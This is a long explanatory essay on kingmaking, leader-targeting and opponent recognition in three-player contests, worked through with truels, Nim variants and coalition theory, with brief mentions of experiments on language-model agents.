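# Opponent recognition and kingmaking among agents in competitions of three or more

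## What kingmaking is and what it means to recognise an opponent

In a contest of three or more parties, one competitor can sometimes decide which of the others wins. Board-game players and game theorists call that competitor a kingmaker. Kingmakers appear in board games, elections and sport, and can appear wherever several AI agents compete. A toy contest between three gladiators shows how one arises.

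The gladiators have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Whoever has the first turn must pick one of the others and fight. The weaker of the two dies, and the survivor loses as much strength as the dead one had. The last gladiator standing wins. The contest can go only six ways:

| First to fight | Attacks | After the first fight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 has strength 1 left and faces 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 has strength 2 left and faces 4 | 4 |
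| 4 | 3 | 4 has strength 1 left and faces 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 has strength 1 left and faces 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 has strength 2 left and faces 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 has strength 1 left and faces 3 | 3 |

The gladiator who takes the first turn never wins, but he can freely choose which of the other two does. Any two of the strengths differ by at most 2, so the survivor of the first fight has at most 2 left, while the gladiator who stood aside has at least 3. Even gladiator 5, the strongest, loses if he goes first.

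A prize for second place narrows that choice only for gladiator 4. He should attack gladiator 3, because he survives that fight and comes second, whereas against gladiator 5 he dies at once. Gladiator 3 comes last whatever he does, and gladiator 5 comes second whatever he does, so the prize doesn't affect their choices.

### Why it takes three

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero. With two players, u₁ + u₂ = 0, so an action that lowers the rival's payoff by d raises the player's own payoff by d. A player who cannot win also cannot choose who does, because the only opponent will win anyway.

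With three players the condition becomes u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0. If player 1 lowers player 2's payoff by d, players 1 and 3 gain d between them, but the equation does not determine how they split it. The gladiator who fights first gets none of this gain because it all goes to the bystander.

This has a consequence for how much a player needs to know about the others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, start from the minimax theorem for two players. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they pick their moves. Then

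max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = V.

The first player can secure the value V whatever the second player does, so in principle a chess program does not need information about its opponent.

That guarantee is not much use with three players, because two of them may do better by acting together. In a game that Hughes and colleagues call Matching, each of three players picks one of two actions. If all three pick the same one, each gets a third of the prize. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half each. Suppose one player always repeats the same action. The other two do best if both choose the opposite, but if only one does, that player gets nothing, so each player's best move depends on what the other will do. In 54% of 1,000 randomly drawn symmetric games with three players and two actions, one player's fixed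 policy could leave the other two with a dilemma about whether to cooperate.

Propp (1998) makes a similar point using pure mathematics in *Three-player impartial games*. His simplest example is Nim with one heap of one counter and one heap of two. Three players take turns removing any number of counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the first player takes one counter from the larger heap, two single counters remain, so the second player must take one and the third player wins. If the first player removes either heap whole, the second player can take everything that remains and win. The first player therefore cannot win but can choose which of the other two does.

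No one else has a winning strategy in that position either, because any two of the three players can stop the third. Propp found that this is usual in three-player games. He also observed that a winning strategy against a perfect opponent is a winning strategy against every opponent only when there are two players. With a third player, it matters who the others are and how they tend to behave, so it helps to be able to tell them apart.

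### Strict and wide senses

In the strict sense, a kingmaker is a player who can no longer win but whose choice decides which other player does. *Three-player combinatorial games* (Brown, 2025) and *Mitigating Non-Strategic Coalitions* (Duncan, 2016) both use the word this way. Duncan gives an example from Yavalath, a board game in which a line of four wins. White and Red each threaten to complete a line, and Black, who cannot win, is to move. White wins if Black blocks Red, and Red wins if Black plays anywhere else.

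Edixhoven and Kosters (2018), in *Player preferences in N-player games*, put the same idea into notation. They describe a position by the list of outcomes among which the player to move can choose, so player 1 is a kingmaker when moving in a position worth [2,3], where the choice is between a win for player 2 and a win for player 3. They then suppose that every player is selfish, meaning that the player takes a certain win when one is available and otherwise prefers some chance of winning to none. A selfish player 1 cannot rank the two outcomes, and they stay incomparable even under a more cautious rule that Edixhoven and Kosters call prudent play. Wanting only to win therefore doesn't determine player 1's move, and Brown notes that anyone who wants to solve three-player games has to add an assumption about what does.

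In the wide sense, kingmaking means acting to decide which rival wins, even if the actor could still win. Film Stories' *The subtleties of kingmaking* applies the term to players who attack the leader even when the attack does nothing for their own position. The wide sense also covers players with excellent prospects. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, describes a model by Amegashie and Runkel of a knockout contest with two semi-finals. The strongest of the four contestants may choose to help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which could look like a favour but is meant to secure an easier opponent in the final.

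Leader-targeting, one of three related terms that overlap with kingmaking, means directing attacks at the rival who is strongest or furthest ahead. Board gamers call it leader bashing, and *Design Flaws to Watch out for in Multiplayer Games* (2007) lists it beside kingmaking among the problems that arise with three or more sides. The same move can be both, as when a player who can no longer win cripples the leader and so hands victory to whoever was second.

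Sabotage is an action that lowers a rival's result without directly raising one's own. Chowdhury and Gürtler define it more narrowly, as a deliberate and costly act that the saboteur expects to profit from. Their definition usually excludes punishing someone for breaking a norm or destroying someone's earnings for pleasure. It is sensible for an economic model, but an observer who sees only the moves cannot apply it, which is a reason to keep the definition broad and discuss motives separately.

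Collusion is open or tacit coordination between competitors that benefits them at the expense of others in the contest. Two players who both attack the leader are not necessarily colluding, since each may have decided independently that the leader is the bigger threat. Still, collusion is always tempting. Propp points out that joining with one player against the third benefits a player if the partner can be trusted to share the prize, at least until the third player offers a larger share.

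### Ways of telling rivals apart

Opponent recognition means telling one rival from another. The most direct way is to read an identity label, which is a name or other tag, true or false, for who or what another agent is. The observer can then apply what it already believes about that agent from outside the contest. For example, an agent that reads "last year's champion" next to a rival's seat can act on it before anyone has moved.

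A lasting pseudonym gives players a record of an opponent's past play, but no knowledge from outside the games. Players on a poker site may not know who "Player 7" is, but they know they played the same person last week, and that is enough for them to hold a grudge or return a favour. Within a single game, a seat at the table serves the same purpose, because players who know no names still know who attacked them two turns ago.

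An agent can recognise an opponent by its moves and style even when names are hidden. These inferences can be wrong, and an experimenter cannot prevent them by changing labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by running groups of language models with labels hidden, true, shuffled or replaced by colours.

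Finally, a competitor may know how strong a rival is, or how far ahead, without knowing who it is. This is enough to target a leader, even though it is not recognition of an identity. Male bowerbirds wreck the decorated nests that other males use to attract mates, and Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a finding that nests with an artificially increased number of berries suffered more destruction. Because the increase was artificial, the attackers seem to have responded to the display rather than to the individual bird. In the board game Puerto Rico, by contrast, players know who their opponents are but keep their victory points hidden, which makes the leader hard to pick out.

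### Four motives, and what happens when the names change

The same attack can come from four different motives. A useful way to separate them is to hide the rivals' names, or swap two names without changing strength, position or seat, and see whether the agent attacks different rivals.

The first case is a competitor who wants to raise its own chance of winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler give a simple version of the reasoning. Contestant i wins if its performance yᵢ beats everyone else's, so its chance is P(yᵢ > the best of the others). If i believes that contestant j will outperform all the remaining rivals, this becomes P(yᵢ > yⱼ), and i gains nothing by sabotaging anyone but j. The calculation doesn't use names, so the attacks should continue as before if names are hidden but strengths remain visible. If the names are swapped, the attacks should stay on the strong player rather than follow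 the name.

In practice, names often carry information about strength. A competitor that has heard of the champion may attack whoever has the champion's name purely out of self-interest, until play shows that the name is misleading. An experimenter can reduce this problem by displaying accurate strengths next to the names, because a competitor that cares only about winning should then ignore the names. In repeated contests, a lasting pseudonym also lets a player reward a useful ally or retaliate against a persistent attacker, so hiding it can change even purely self-interested play.

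A player who cannot win is in a different position, because none of its choices affect its own chance of winning. In Chowdhury and Gürtler's model, a contestant increases sabotage against a rival until the gain in its own winning probability, multiplied by the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's, equals the extra cost. For a strict kingmaker that gain is zero against every rival, so the model predicts no costly sabotage. Any that occurs must have another source, such as a wish for second place, revenge for something earlier in the game, or a whim. Revenge should not change if names are swapped before the game begins, or if they are hidden but the seats stay distinguishable, because the grudge is against whoever attacked from that seat. If the kingmaker's choice does follow the names, something from outside the game is influencing it. Hopeless positions are therefore unusually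 good places to look for favouritism, because the strongest competing explanation, that the player is trying to improve its own chance of winning, is already ruled out.

The third possibility is an interest outside the game. Two competitors may have the same owner, one may have bet on another, or one may have been promised a side payment. To reduce this risk, the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world chess title, has players from the same national federation meet in the first round, before anyone can know which results will matter. Hiding names should stop this kind of help, unless the partners can find each other through an agreed signal or a recognisable style. Swapping names should send the help to the wrong player, at least for a while. However, a team already sure of reaching the next round may want the weakest of the others to advance with it. Because this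 interest depends on the other teams' strength, it would remain if names were hidden and disappear only if strengths were hidden.

The fourth motive is a liking or dislike for a particular person, company, nationality or type of program because of its identity alone, with nothing to gain from acting on it. As with most outside interests, the favour or hostility should disappear when names are removed and follow the names when they are moved to other players, so changing names cannot distinguish the two motives. To do that, the experimenter has to keep the names and remove the outside payoff. If the help then stops, the payoff was the motive, whereas continued help suggests attachment.

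Tests that swap players' names can mislead in two ways. A competitor that recognises a rival by style may treat it the same under a false name, making it look as if identity did not matter. The order in which players are listed can also affect how they play. In the simulations behind *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), language-model agents listed first in the prompt, as "Agent 1", mostly settled on never cooperating and played markedly more aggressively than those listed second. An experimenter who swaps names without also shuffling the order could mistake this effect for a reaction to the name.

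## Three-way duels and why the strongest is attacked

A truel is a duel among three players, each of whom chooses whom to shoot at. It is a simple model of a contest in which players who want only to win must still decide which rival to attack. The best shot can have the lowest chance of winning. A version appeared in Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* in 1946. The economist Martin Shubik analysed another in "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?" in 1954 and later gave the game its name.

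### The random truel

Players A, B and C hit any target they aim at with probabilities a, b and c, where a > b > c, and everyone knows these probabilities. On each turn, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and fires. A hit eliminates the target, and a miss changes nothing. The last player left wins.

Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* treats the three-way duel as a Markov chain, a process in which the chances of the next step depend only on the current state. The states are the possible sets of survivors: all three players (ABC) at the start, then two (AB, AC or BC), and finally one.

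The duels are easiest to solve first. If only A and B remain, on each turn A eliminates B with probability a/2 and B eliminates A with probability b/2. Misses only delay the result, so A wins with probability a/(a + b). Who fired the previous shot doesn't matter, because a fresh draw picks the next shooter. The other duels work the same way.

Now go back to the start, and suppose that all three players choose their targets by tossing a coin. Write S for a + b + c. The first player to fall is B with probability (a + c)/2S and C with probability (a + b)/2S. A's chance of winning is therefore

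P(A) = (a + c)/2S × a/(a + c) + (a + b)/2S × a/(a + b) = a/S.

By the same calculation B wins with probability b/S and C with probability c/S, so each player's chance is proportional to its hit rate.

If instead everyone aims at the stronger of the two rivals, A shoots at B, while B and C both shoot at A. Nobody shoots at C. The first to fall is B with probability a/S, or A with probability (b + c)/S, and then

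P(A) = a/S × a/(a + c)

P(B) = (b + c)/S × b/(b + c) = b/S

P(C) = a/S × c/(a + c) + (b + c)/S × c/(b + c) = c(2a + c)/((a + c)S).

Suppose A never misses, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50%:

| How players choose targets | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| The stronger rival | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |

Recognising strength is enough to reverse the order of winning chances. B's chance is the same in both rows, and C's rises by as much as A's falls. The order is also reversed in Shubik's own example, where hit rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give winning chances of about 30%, 33% and 37%.

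The weakest player isn't always the favourite, though. Being the common target multiplies A's chance of winning by a/(a + c), but A can still be the favourite if its lead in accuracy is large enough. If A never misses, C does better than A only when c is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Against rivals who hit 50% and 30% of the time, a perfect shot still wins 43% of truels. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* fixes A's hit rate at 1 and maps which player is the favourite for every combination of the other two rates. A is the favourite over the largest region of that map.

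### Why each player aims at the stronger rival

The choice of target matters only if the shot hits, in which case the shooter faces the remaining rival in a duel. A player with hit rate x beats one with hit rate y with probability x/(x + y). This probability rises as y falls, so the shooter does better to remove the stronger rival and duel the weaker. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a summary of a 1997 article by the game theorists Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, describes the rule as firing at the opponent you would least like to face alone.

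Shooting in the air doesn't help in the random truel either. A player who waits will eventually face the weaker rival alone, face the stronger rival alone or be eliminated. On average, these outcomes are worse than facing the weaker rival alone, which the player can achieve immediately by hitting the stronger one.

Aiming at the stronger rival is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Amengual and Toral checked this for hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 by listing all eight combinations of targets. The chances below come from the formulas above:

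| A aims at | B aims at | C aims at | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | B | 58.0% | 34.8% | 7.2% |
| C | C | A | 43.5% | 48.2% | 8.4% |
| C | A | B | 38.6% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| C | A | A | 24.2% | 54.1% | 21.7% |
| B | C | B | 62.8% | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| B | C | A | 48.3% | 28.8% | 22.9% |
| B | A | B | 43.5% | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| B | A | A | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |

In the top row, everyone aims at the weaker rival. C can raise its chance from 7.2% to 8.4% by switching to A. B then does better by switching to A as well, and A then does better by switching from C to B. This leads to the bottom row, where nobody can gain by switching. The players reach that row from any starting row, in whatever order they reconsider their targets.

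In the bottom row, B and C each calculate separately that they should target A, and they turn on each other as soon as A is gone. This doesn't require an alliance or a shared grudge against A, though it could look like either to an observer.

However, B has a much stronger incentive to shoot at A than C does. If B shoots at C instead, B's chance of winning drops by about 6 percentage points. If C shoots at B instead of A, C loses only about 1 point, but A's chance rises from 29.0% to 43.5% and B's falls from 34.8% to 21.4%. C can thus act as a kingmaker in the wide sense while barely reducing its own chance of winning. A slight liking for A, or a small side payment, could be enough to change C's target. The middle player's choices are a better place to look for a strong preference, because acting on one lowers that player's chance of winning more.

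### Taking turns, and missing on purpose

In another version the players shoot in a fixed, repeating order, from weakest to strongest. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, work through a case before turning to their quantum version. C hits one time in three, B two times in three, and A every time. A and B shoot at each other while both are alive, and C can shoot at A, shoot at B or fire in the air.

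If C shoots first in a duel against B, C's chance of winning, w, satisfies w = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3)w, because the duel starts again if both miss. That gives w = 3/7. If C shoots first against A, C's chance of winning is 1/3, because A never misses.

Suppose C fires in the air. B then hits A with probability 2/3, which leaves C shooting first against B. If B misses, A eliminates B and C shoots first against A. C's chance is

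2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%.

If C shoots at A and hits, B gets the first shot in their duel. C then wins only if B misses first, with probability 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. If C misses A, the game continues as if C had fired in the air. C's chance is

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or about 31%.

Shooting at B is worse still. If C hits B, A shoots next and kills C, so C can survive only by missing, and C's chance is 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or about 26%. C should therefore miss on purpose, which leaves B with a 24/63 chance of winning and A, the perfect shot, with only 14/63.

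Passing helps C because shooting first in a duel is an advantage. C beats B with probability 3/7 when C shoots first, but only 1/7 when B does. If C kills A, B shoots first in the duel that follows, whereas if C waits for one opponent to kill the other, C always does. In the random truel, C's chance of beating B is 1/3 no matter who eliminated A. With the same hit rates, passing there would slightly reduce C's overall chance of winning, from 29.2% to 28.3%.

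Toral and Amengual give a general condition for the fixed order, reproducing a result of Kilgour's. C should shoot at A if

a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc) > 0,

and should pass if the expression is negative. When A never misses, the condition for shooting simplifies to b < (1 − b)²(1 − c). C therefore always passes if B's hit rate is above about 0.38.

Ferguson writes in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* that the weakest player always passes when the order is fixed, which is slightly too strong. If C, B and A have hit rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, C wins 15.5% of the time by shooting at A and 15.1% by passing. If C hits A, B shoots first in the remaining duel, but B is such a poor shot that this does C little harm.

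All of this assumes that a missed shot has no later consequences. If players can respond to where earlier shots were aimed, fighting between the two strongest is not the only rational outcome of a fixed-order truel. Suppose the order is B, A, C, and three passes in a row end the game with no winner. B and A can both pass, which forces C to shoot at someone or get nothing. If C hits B, A shoots next and wins. With hit rates of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.8 for C, one such equilibrium gives A a 75% chance of winning, compared with 2% if B opens by shooting at A. The equilibrium is delicate because C has to randomise between targets in the right proportion, and B's next move has to depend on where C aimed.

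### Perfect shots, limited bullets and simultaneous fire

If all three players are perfect shots, none is a better target for being stronger, and the number of bullets and rounds becomes more important. Suppose they shoot in a fixed order with one bullet each. As *Truel in the Sun* explains, the first player should miss on purpose. Killing one opponent would leave the other free to shoot back, but after a deliberate miss the first player has no bullets left and is no longer a threat, so the other two fight each other.

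Flitney and Abbott describe a stalemate in truels with unlimited bullets, where nobody wants to make the first kill because the killer becomes the survivor's next target. A known limit on the number of rounds can break the stalemate. In *Backward induction is not robust* (1998), Brams and Kilgour found that players invariably shoot from the start if the number of rounds is bounded. If it is unbounded, they may never shoot, even though the truel is certain to end at some point.

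In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) add dislike to the game. Their players are perfect shots who want first to survive and then to have as few surviving opponents as possible. They care which opponent survives only if exactly one does, and in that case each player would rather see one particular rival, its "antagonist", dead.

This preference only breaks ties, but it can decide the whole game. With a fixed order and two or more rounds, exactly one player survives. If neither of a player's opponents regards that player as the antagonist, that player survives. Swapping names would change the targets here, but not in the random truel with unequal hit rates.

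A one-round game can produce a kingmaker in the strict sense. Usually the first player fires in the air, the second shoots the third, and the first two survive. But if both later players dislike the first player most, the first cannot survive. If it fires in the air, the second does the same and the third shoots the first. The first player can only choose which rival survives, so it shoots the one it dislikes more, and the other then shoots it.

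When all the survivors fire at once, poor marksmanship can again be an advantage. In *The simultaneous truel*, Kilgour (1971) examined players who care only about their own survival and decide only whom to shoot. In many cases he found a single equilibrium, in which the worst marksman is the most likely to survive. Bossert and colleagues found that when perfect marksmen fire simultaneously over several rounds, nobody survives in equilibrium. If the players could make an enforceable agreement, they could all hold their fire and live, and no individual or pair could be sure of doing better by breaking away.

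### Who wins over many truels

A good shot can be the least likely to win a particular truel and still win more often than a bad shot over many truels. Toral and Amengual imagined a population with hit rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and drew groups of three from it at random. When turns were random and everyone aimed at the stronger rival, players with hit rates close to 1 won most often. The best shot has the lowest chance of winning only with certain combinations of hit rates, which most groups don't have.

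A fixed order with the weakest first has a larger effect. The most common winners then had hit rates of about 0.57, so a middling player did better than a poor or an excellent one.

Strong players do worse in larger groups. Amengual and Toral simulated contests with random turns in which everyone aimed at the strongest remaining opponent. With four players, the first one eliminated was most often one of the best shots, and the most common hit rate among winners was about 0.45. That rate moved towards zero as the number of players rose to 50. Because Amengual and Toral imposed the targeting rule, their simulations do not establish that it is the best strategy in a large group. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024) proves that an equilibrium in fixed strategies exists for any number of players, but leaves the option of passing for future work.

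Ferguson examines how good a shot a player should want to be by letting three players choose their hit rates in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, before they play the random truel. The first chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1, and the third chooses a little under 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 respectively. The third player benefits from being slightly weaker than the first, because nobody shoots at it while all three are alive. In the fixed-order version, the choices are about 0.20, 0.47 and 1, and the player who never misses is the most likely to win, at 42%, because the other two have kept their hit rates low.

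### When strengths are hidden, targets are fixed or losers stay in

The reversal in the random truel depends on players knowing each other's strengths. If nobody does, they can only pick targets at random, and A's chance goes back up from 29% to 43%. So the strongest player has the most to gain from hiding its strength.

C, the weakest player, has an advantage almost entirely because A and B recognise each other as threats. With the same hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, C's chance of winning rises from 21.7% to just 22.3% if only C knows who is strong. If A and B know and C shoots at random, C wins 35.7% of the time, nearly as often as when everyone knows.

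Not knowing which opponent is stronger hurts the weakest player more when the shooting order is fixed. In *Truels and strategies for survival*, Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) simulated a weakest player who shoots first and picks a target at random, while the other two shoot at each other. The weakest player was the favourite only in a narrow range of hit rates, but in a much wider range if it passed. In the example with hit rates of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the weakest player, C, has a 40% chance of winning if it passes and a 29% chance if it chooses its target by coin toss.

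Players choose targets by the threat they perceive, which may not match a rival's real prospects. *How Trump Triumphed* (Castanheira, Huck and colleagues, 2020) modelled a party primary as a truel in which the others expect one candidate, "the buffoon", to self-destruct. Participants in a laboratory experiment recognised the buffoon and attacked someone else, which raised the buffoon's chance of winning. Those who responded best to their opponents' play showed this pattern most strongly. *Development and Test of a Model of Conflict in a Truel* (Hartman, 1970) tested a mathematical model on groups of three people and found that it fitted some of their choices of target badly.

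Players also need to be free to choose their targets. In a league that pairs every team with every other, two weak teams can't both spend all their games attacking the strongest. Partial limits on that choice also matter. Amengual and Toral placed 2,500 players from three groups on a grid, where they could fight only their neighbours and never shot at their own group. The groups had hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and the weakest started with 40% of the players. In the run they show with random turns, the strongest group won. Truels removed many players early, and the scattered survivors then met more often in duels, where better aim is an advantage. When the weakest player in each fight shot first, the weakest group won.

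The third condition is elimination. Amengual and Toral also replaced shooting with persuasion: a successful player converts the target to its own opinion, and the game ends when all three agree. The best strategy is still to target the most persuasive rival. But with persuasion rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the three opinions win about 39%, 38% and 23% of the time, so the weakest is no longer the favourite. Once A has converted someone, two of the three players are spreading A's opinion, which makes it hard to stop. People may therefore keep attacking the strong in contests where this no longer puts the weakest ahead.

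The reason to attack at all depends on a prize for the last survivor. Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, studied two players who instead earn a payoff for every turn they stay alive and nothing for a kill. Always shooting is an equilibrium, but so is never shooting, because killing an opponent who holds fire brings no extra reward.

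## The choice of a player who cannot win

Every player in a truel has some reason to prefer one target to the other, even if the better choice raises its chance of winning by only a percentage point. A strict kingmaker who cares only about winning has no such reason, so the usual methods of game theory allow several outcomes, with different winners.

### Three equilibria with three winners

In *Determinacy for infinite games with more than two players with preferences*, Löwe gives an example with three players: Jill, her husband Jeff and their friend John. Jill moves first. She can end the game, in which case Jeff wins, or pass the move to Jeff, who must name Jill or John as the winner.

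Theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction. They start with the last decision, assume that the player there chooses the option with the highest payoff, and use that result to work out the decision before it. If the winner gets 1 and the others get 0, Jeff gets 0 whoever he names, so both choices are best replies and the first step of the method doesn't determine which one he makes.

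A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating, even at points that play never reaches. Leaving aside coin tosses, this game has three:

| Jill's move | Whom Jeff would name | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Jill | Jill |
| Passes | John | John |
| Ends the game | John | Jeff |

The one remaining combination fails because Jill would not end the game if Jeff were going to name her. In the last row, Jill loses whatever she does, so she is also a kingmaker, and giving Jeff the win is as good a reply as any other.

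Backward induction gives a single answer in finite games with "no relevant ties". In *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) defines this roughly to mean that, for any two endings, the last player whose move could still have led to either is not indifferent between them. Jeff is that player for the ending where Jill wins and the ending where John wins, and he is indifferent, so the game does not meet this condition.

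*On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) argues that ties can't be removed here by changing the payoffs very slightly, as they can in many other problems, because a tiny change for the indifferent player can make a large difference to everyone else. If Jeff had a preference for Jill worth a millionth of the prize, it would settle his choice and John would lose the whole prize. Jeff's preference can also decide whether he himself wins, even though he gains nothing from either option when he makes the choice. If he is known to lean towards John, Jill has nothing to gain by passing and may end the game in Jeff's favour, but if he is known to lean towards her, she passes and he loses.

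### What each assumption settles

Loeb (1996), in *Stable Winning Coalitions*, concludes that nobody can evaluate a kingmaker's position without some psychological information about the kingmaker. Mathematicians have supplied that information in several ways, and the result of Jill's game depends on which one they choose:

| Assumption about players | Result of Jill's game |
|---|---|
| None | Nobody can force a win |
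| They prefer some chance of winning to none | Jill passes, and either Jill or John wins |
| They also toss a coin when they cannot win | Jill and John each win half the time |
| They take revenge on whoever ruined their chances | Jeff would name John, so Jill can only choose between John and Jeff |
| Everyone knows that Jeff prefers Jill to John | Jill wins |
| Everyone knows that Jeff prefers John to Jill | Jill's own preference decides between John and Jeff |

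Propp makes no assumption about how a player who cannot win will choose. He asks only whether a player can force a win however the other two play, and calls a position "queer" if none of the three can. This is enough to prove some surprising results. For example, suppose the second player has a winning strategy in each of two games. If the games are combined so that each turn is a move in either one, the second player never has a winning strategy. But Propp's approach leaves most positions undecided.

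Loeb's calculation with random game trees gives an idea of how many. Each position offers two moves, a random player makes each choice, and a random player wins at each ending. Let a be the chance that a particular player can force a win in a tree of some depth. In a tree one move deeper, that player needs a winning branch on one side if it moves first, which happens a third of the time, and on both sides if someone else does. The new chance is therefore

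⅓(2a − a²) + ⅔a² = a(⅔ + ⅓a).

This figure starts at a third and shrinks at every step. At a depth of ten moves, some player can force a win in only about 3% of trees. Loeb warns against applying such numbers to any particular game, since real games aren't random trees.

Loeb distinguishes between the undecided positions by looking for coalitions that can guarantee a win for one of their members whatever the outsiders do. Such a coalition is stable if the outsiders' choices could make any member the winner and no smaller part of it is stable. In Jill's game, the only stable coalition is Jill and John. Jill can pass, which leaves Jeff to choose between them. Loeb proved that every such game has at least one stable coalition, even though coalition members cannot share the prize. The classification narrows the list of possible winners but does not determine which of them wins.

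A player who cannot win gains nothing from being able to choose the winner. Loeb notes that a player would rather have a rival choose between that player and someone else than make the choice between two rivals itself. His finer classification rests on this preference and on a rule of impartiality, under which a player's preferences stay the same if its two opponents swap places. These rules reduce every three-player game to one of three families, each a chain of choices about who will choose.

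Revenge can reverse the value of these positions. Suppose player 1 must decide whether player 2 or player 3 will name the winner, and nobody can name themselves. If the others are unbiased, player 1 wins half the time. But whoever player 1 picks loses their own chance of winning. If both are vengeful, the one picked will name the other, so player 1 cannot win. The mathematician Philip Straffin built a theory of three-player games on a revenge rule of this kind. Propp objects that a strategy based on this rule works only against opponents who can see to the end of the game and recognise that they have lost, and he wonders why anyone who could see that far would be playing.

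Coin tossing has a different defect, which is that irrelevant rules can change the odds. In Loeb's example, chess players may move rooks with either hand but other pieces only with the left. A player who picks at random from the list of legal moves is then more likely to move a rook.

Another approach is to make second place worth something. Robert Li ranked players by how recently they had moved when the game ended, which Nowakowski, Santos and Silva (2021), in *Three-player nim with podium rule*, describe as trying to move last but one if you can't move last. In Nim with heaps of one and two counters, the first player still cannot win, but now has a reason to prefer one move to another. Taking one counter from the larger heap leaves the first player third, while taking the single counter lets the second player clear the other heap and win, which puts the first player second.

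Li's rule also solves Nim. With three players, the player to move finishes last under best play exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary, have a number of ones divisible by three in every column. Suetsugu, in *Multiplayer Games as Extension of Misère Games*, treats Li's rule as one case of a more general assumption, that each player ranks all the possible winners and everyone knows everyone's ranking. Under that assumption, a theorem of Krawec's guarantees a unique result. Löwe extends the idea to some infinite games, including those in which every win is certain after finitely many moves.

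Known rankings determine the outcome, but players must know a lot to rely on them. Löwe notes that Jill can count on winning only if she is sure that Jeff prefers her and understands the game. If both are true, she wins without any agreement between them or benefit to him, so a result that looks like collusion may come from one player correctly predicting another.

The assumptions also differ in whether the opponents' identities matter. Li's ranking depends only on the order of play, and Loeb's impartial players ignore who their opponents are. A ranking of particular people, such as Jeff's preference for his wife, would keep them in the same order even if they changed seats.

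Edixhoven and Kosters tried to do without rankings, using Clobber, a game in which players capture neighbouring tokens and the last to move wins. On a strip holding tokens of players 1, 2, 2 and 3, with player 2 to move, player 2 must capture 1 or 3, and whichever of them is left then captures a token of player 2 and wins. They labelled each position by the choices of winner it contained. On strips of 13 squares they found 1,441,816 different labels, which fell to 256,975 when they assumed selfish players and to 14 when they assumed prudent ones. Treating losses to different rivals as equally bad orders positions in the same way as prudence. Even so, the 14 labels still include ones such as "player 2 chooses between 1 and 3".

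### Favours, grudges and later games

In a two-player game that isn't zero-sum, a player who is indifferent between two moves can choose the one that is better for the other player. *Tie-breaking in self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which players take turns removing counters from a heap and keep what they take. Each player commits beforehand to breaking ties either in the opponent's favor (friendly) or against the opponent (antagonistic). With 14 counters and moves of three or five, the first player gets 8 either way, while the second gets 6 if the first is friendly and 5 if the first is antagonistic. Bhagat and colleagues proved that when only two move sizes are allowed, neither player does worse if both are friendly than if both are antagonistic.

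A kingmaker can't be friendly to everyone, because giving one rival the win takes it from the other. Megiddo therefore defines a friendly choice towards a particular player as the move that is best for that player among those that are best for the chooser. This lets a player return favours without worsening its own result.

Suppose Ann first decides whether Bob gets a point. Bob then decides whether Ann gets one, and his decision doesn't affect his own score. If Bob always rewards Ann, she has no reason to help him. If he rewards her only when she has helped, her best move is to help, and both get a point. Bob gains nothing from his choice when he makes it, but he gets a point because Ann expects him to reward her help. The same reasoning applies to threats. An ordinary threat may not be credible because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it, whereas a kingmaker loses nothing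 by taking revenge.

Repeated meetings extend this to punishments that do cost something. Suppose a rival attacks a player, and the player can punish it at a cost of k now. If the rival recognises the player in later games, it leaves the player alone, which is worth g per game. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next game. Being left alone in all later games is then worth

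d·g + d²·g + d³·g + … = d·g/(1 − d).

If the rival will recognise the player again with probability q, punishing pays when

k < q·d·g/(1 − d).

For example, let k be 0.2 of a prize, g be 0.05 and d be 0.9. Being left alone is then worth 0.45 in total, so q must exceed 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. If the discount factor d is the probability of another game after each one, a value of 0.9 means nine more games on average, and 0.8 means only four. With four, being left alone is worth 0.2 in total, which equals k, so the player gains nothing overall by punishing even if recognition is certain.

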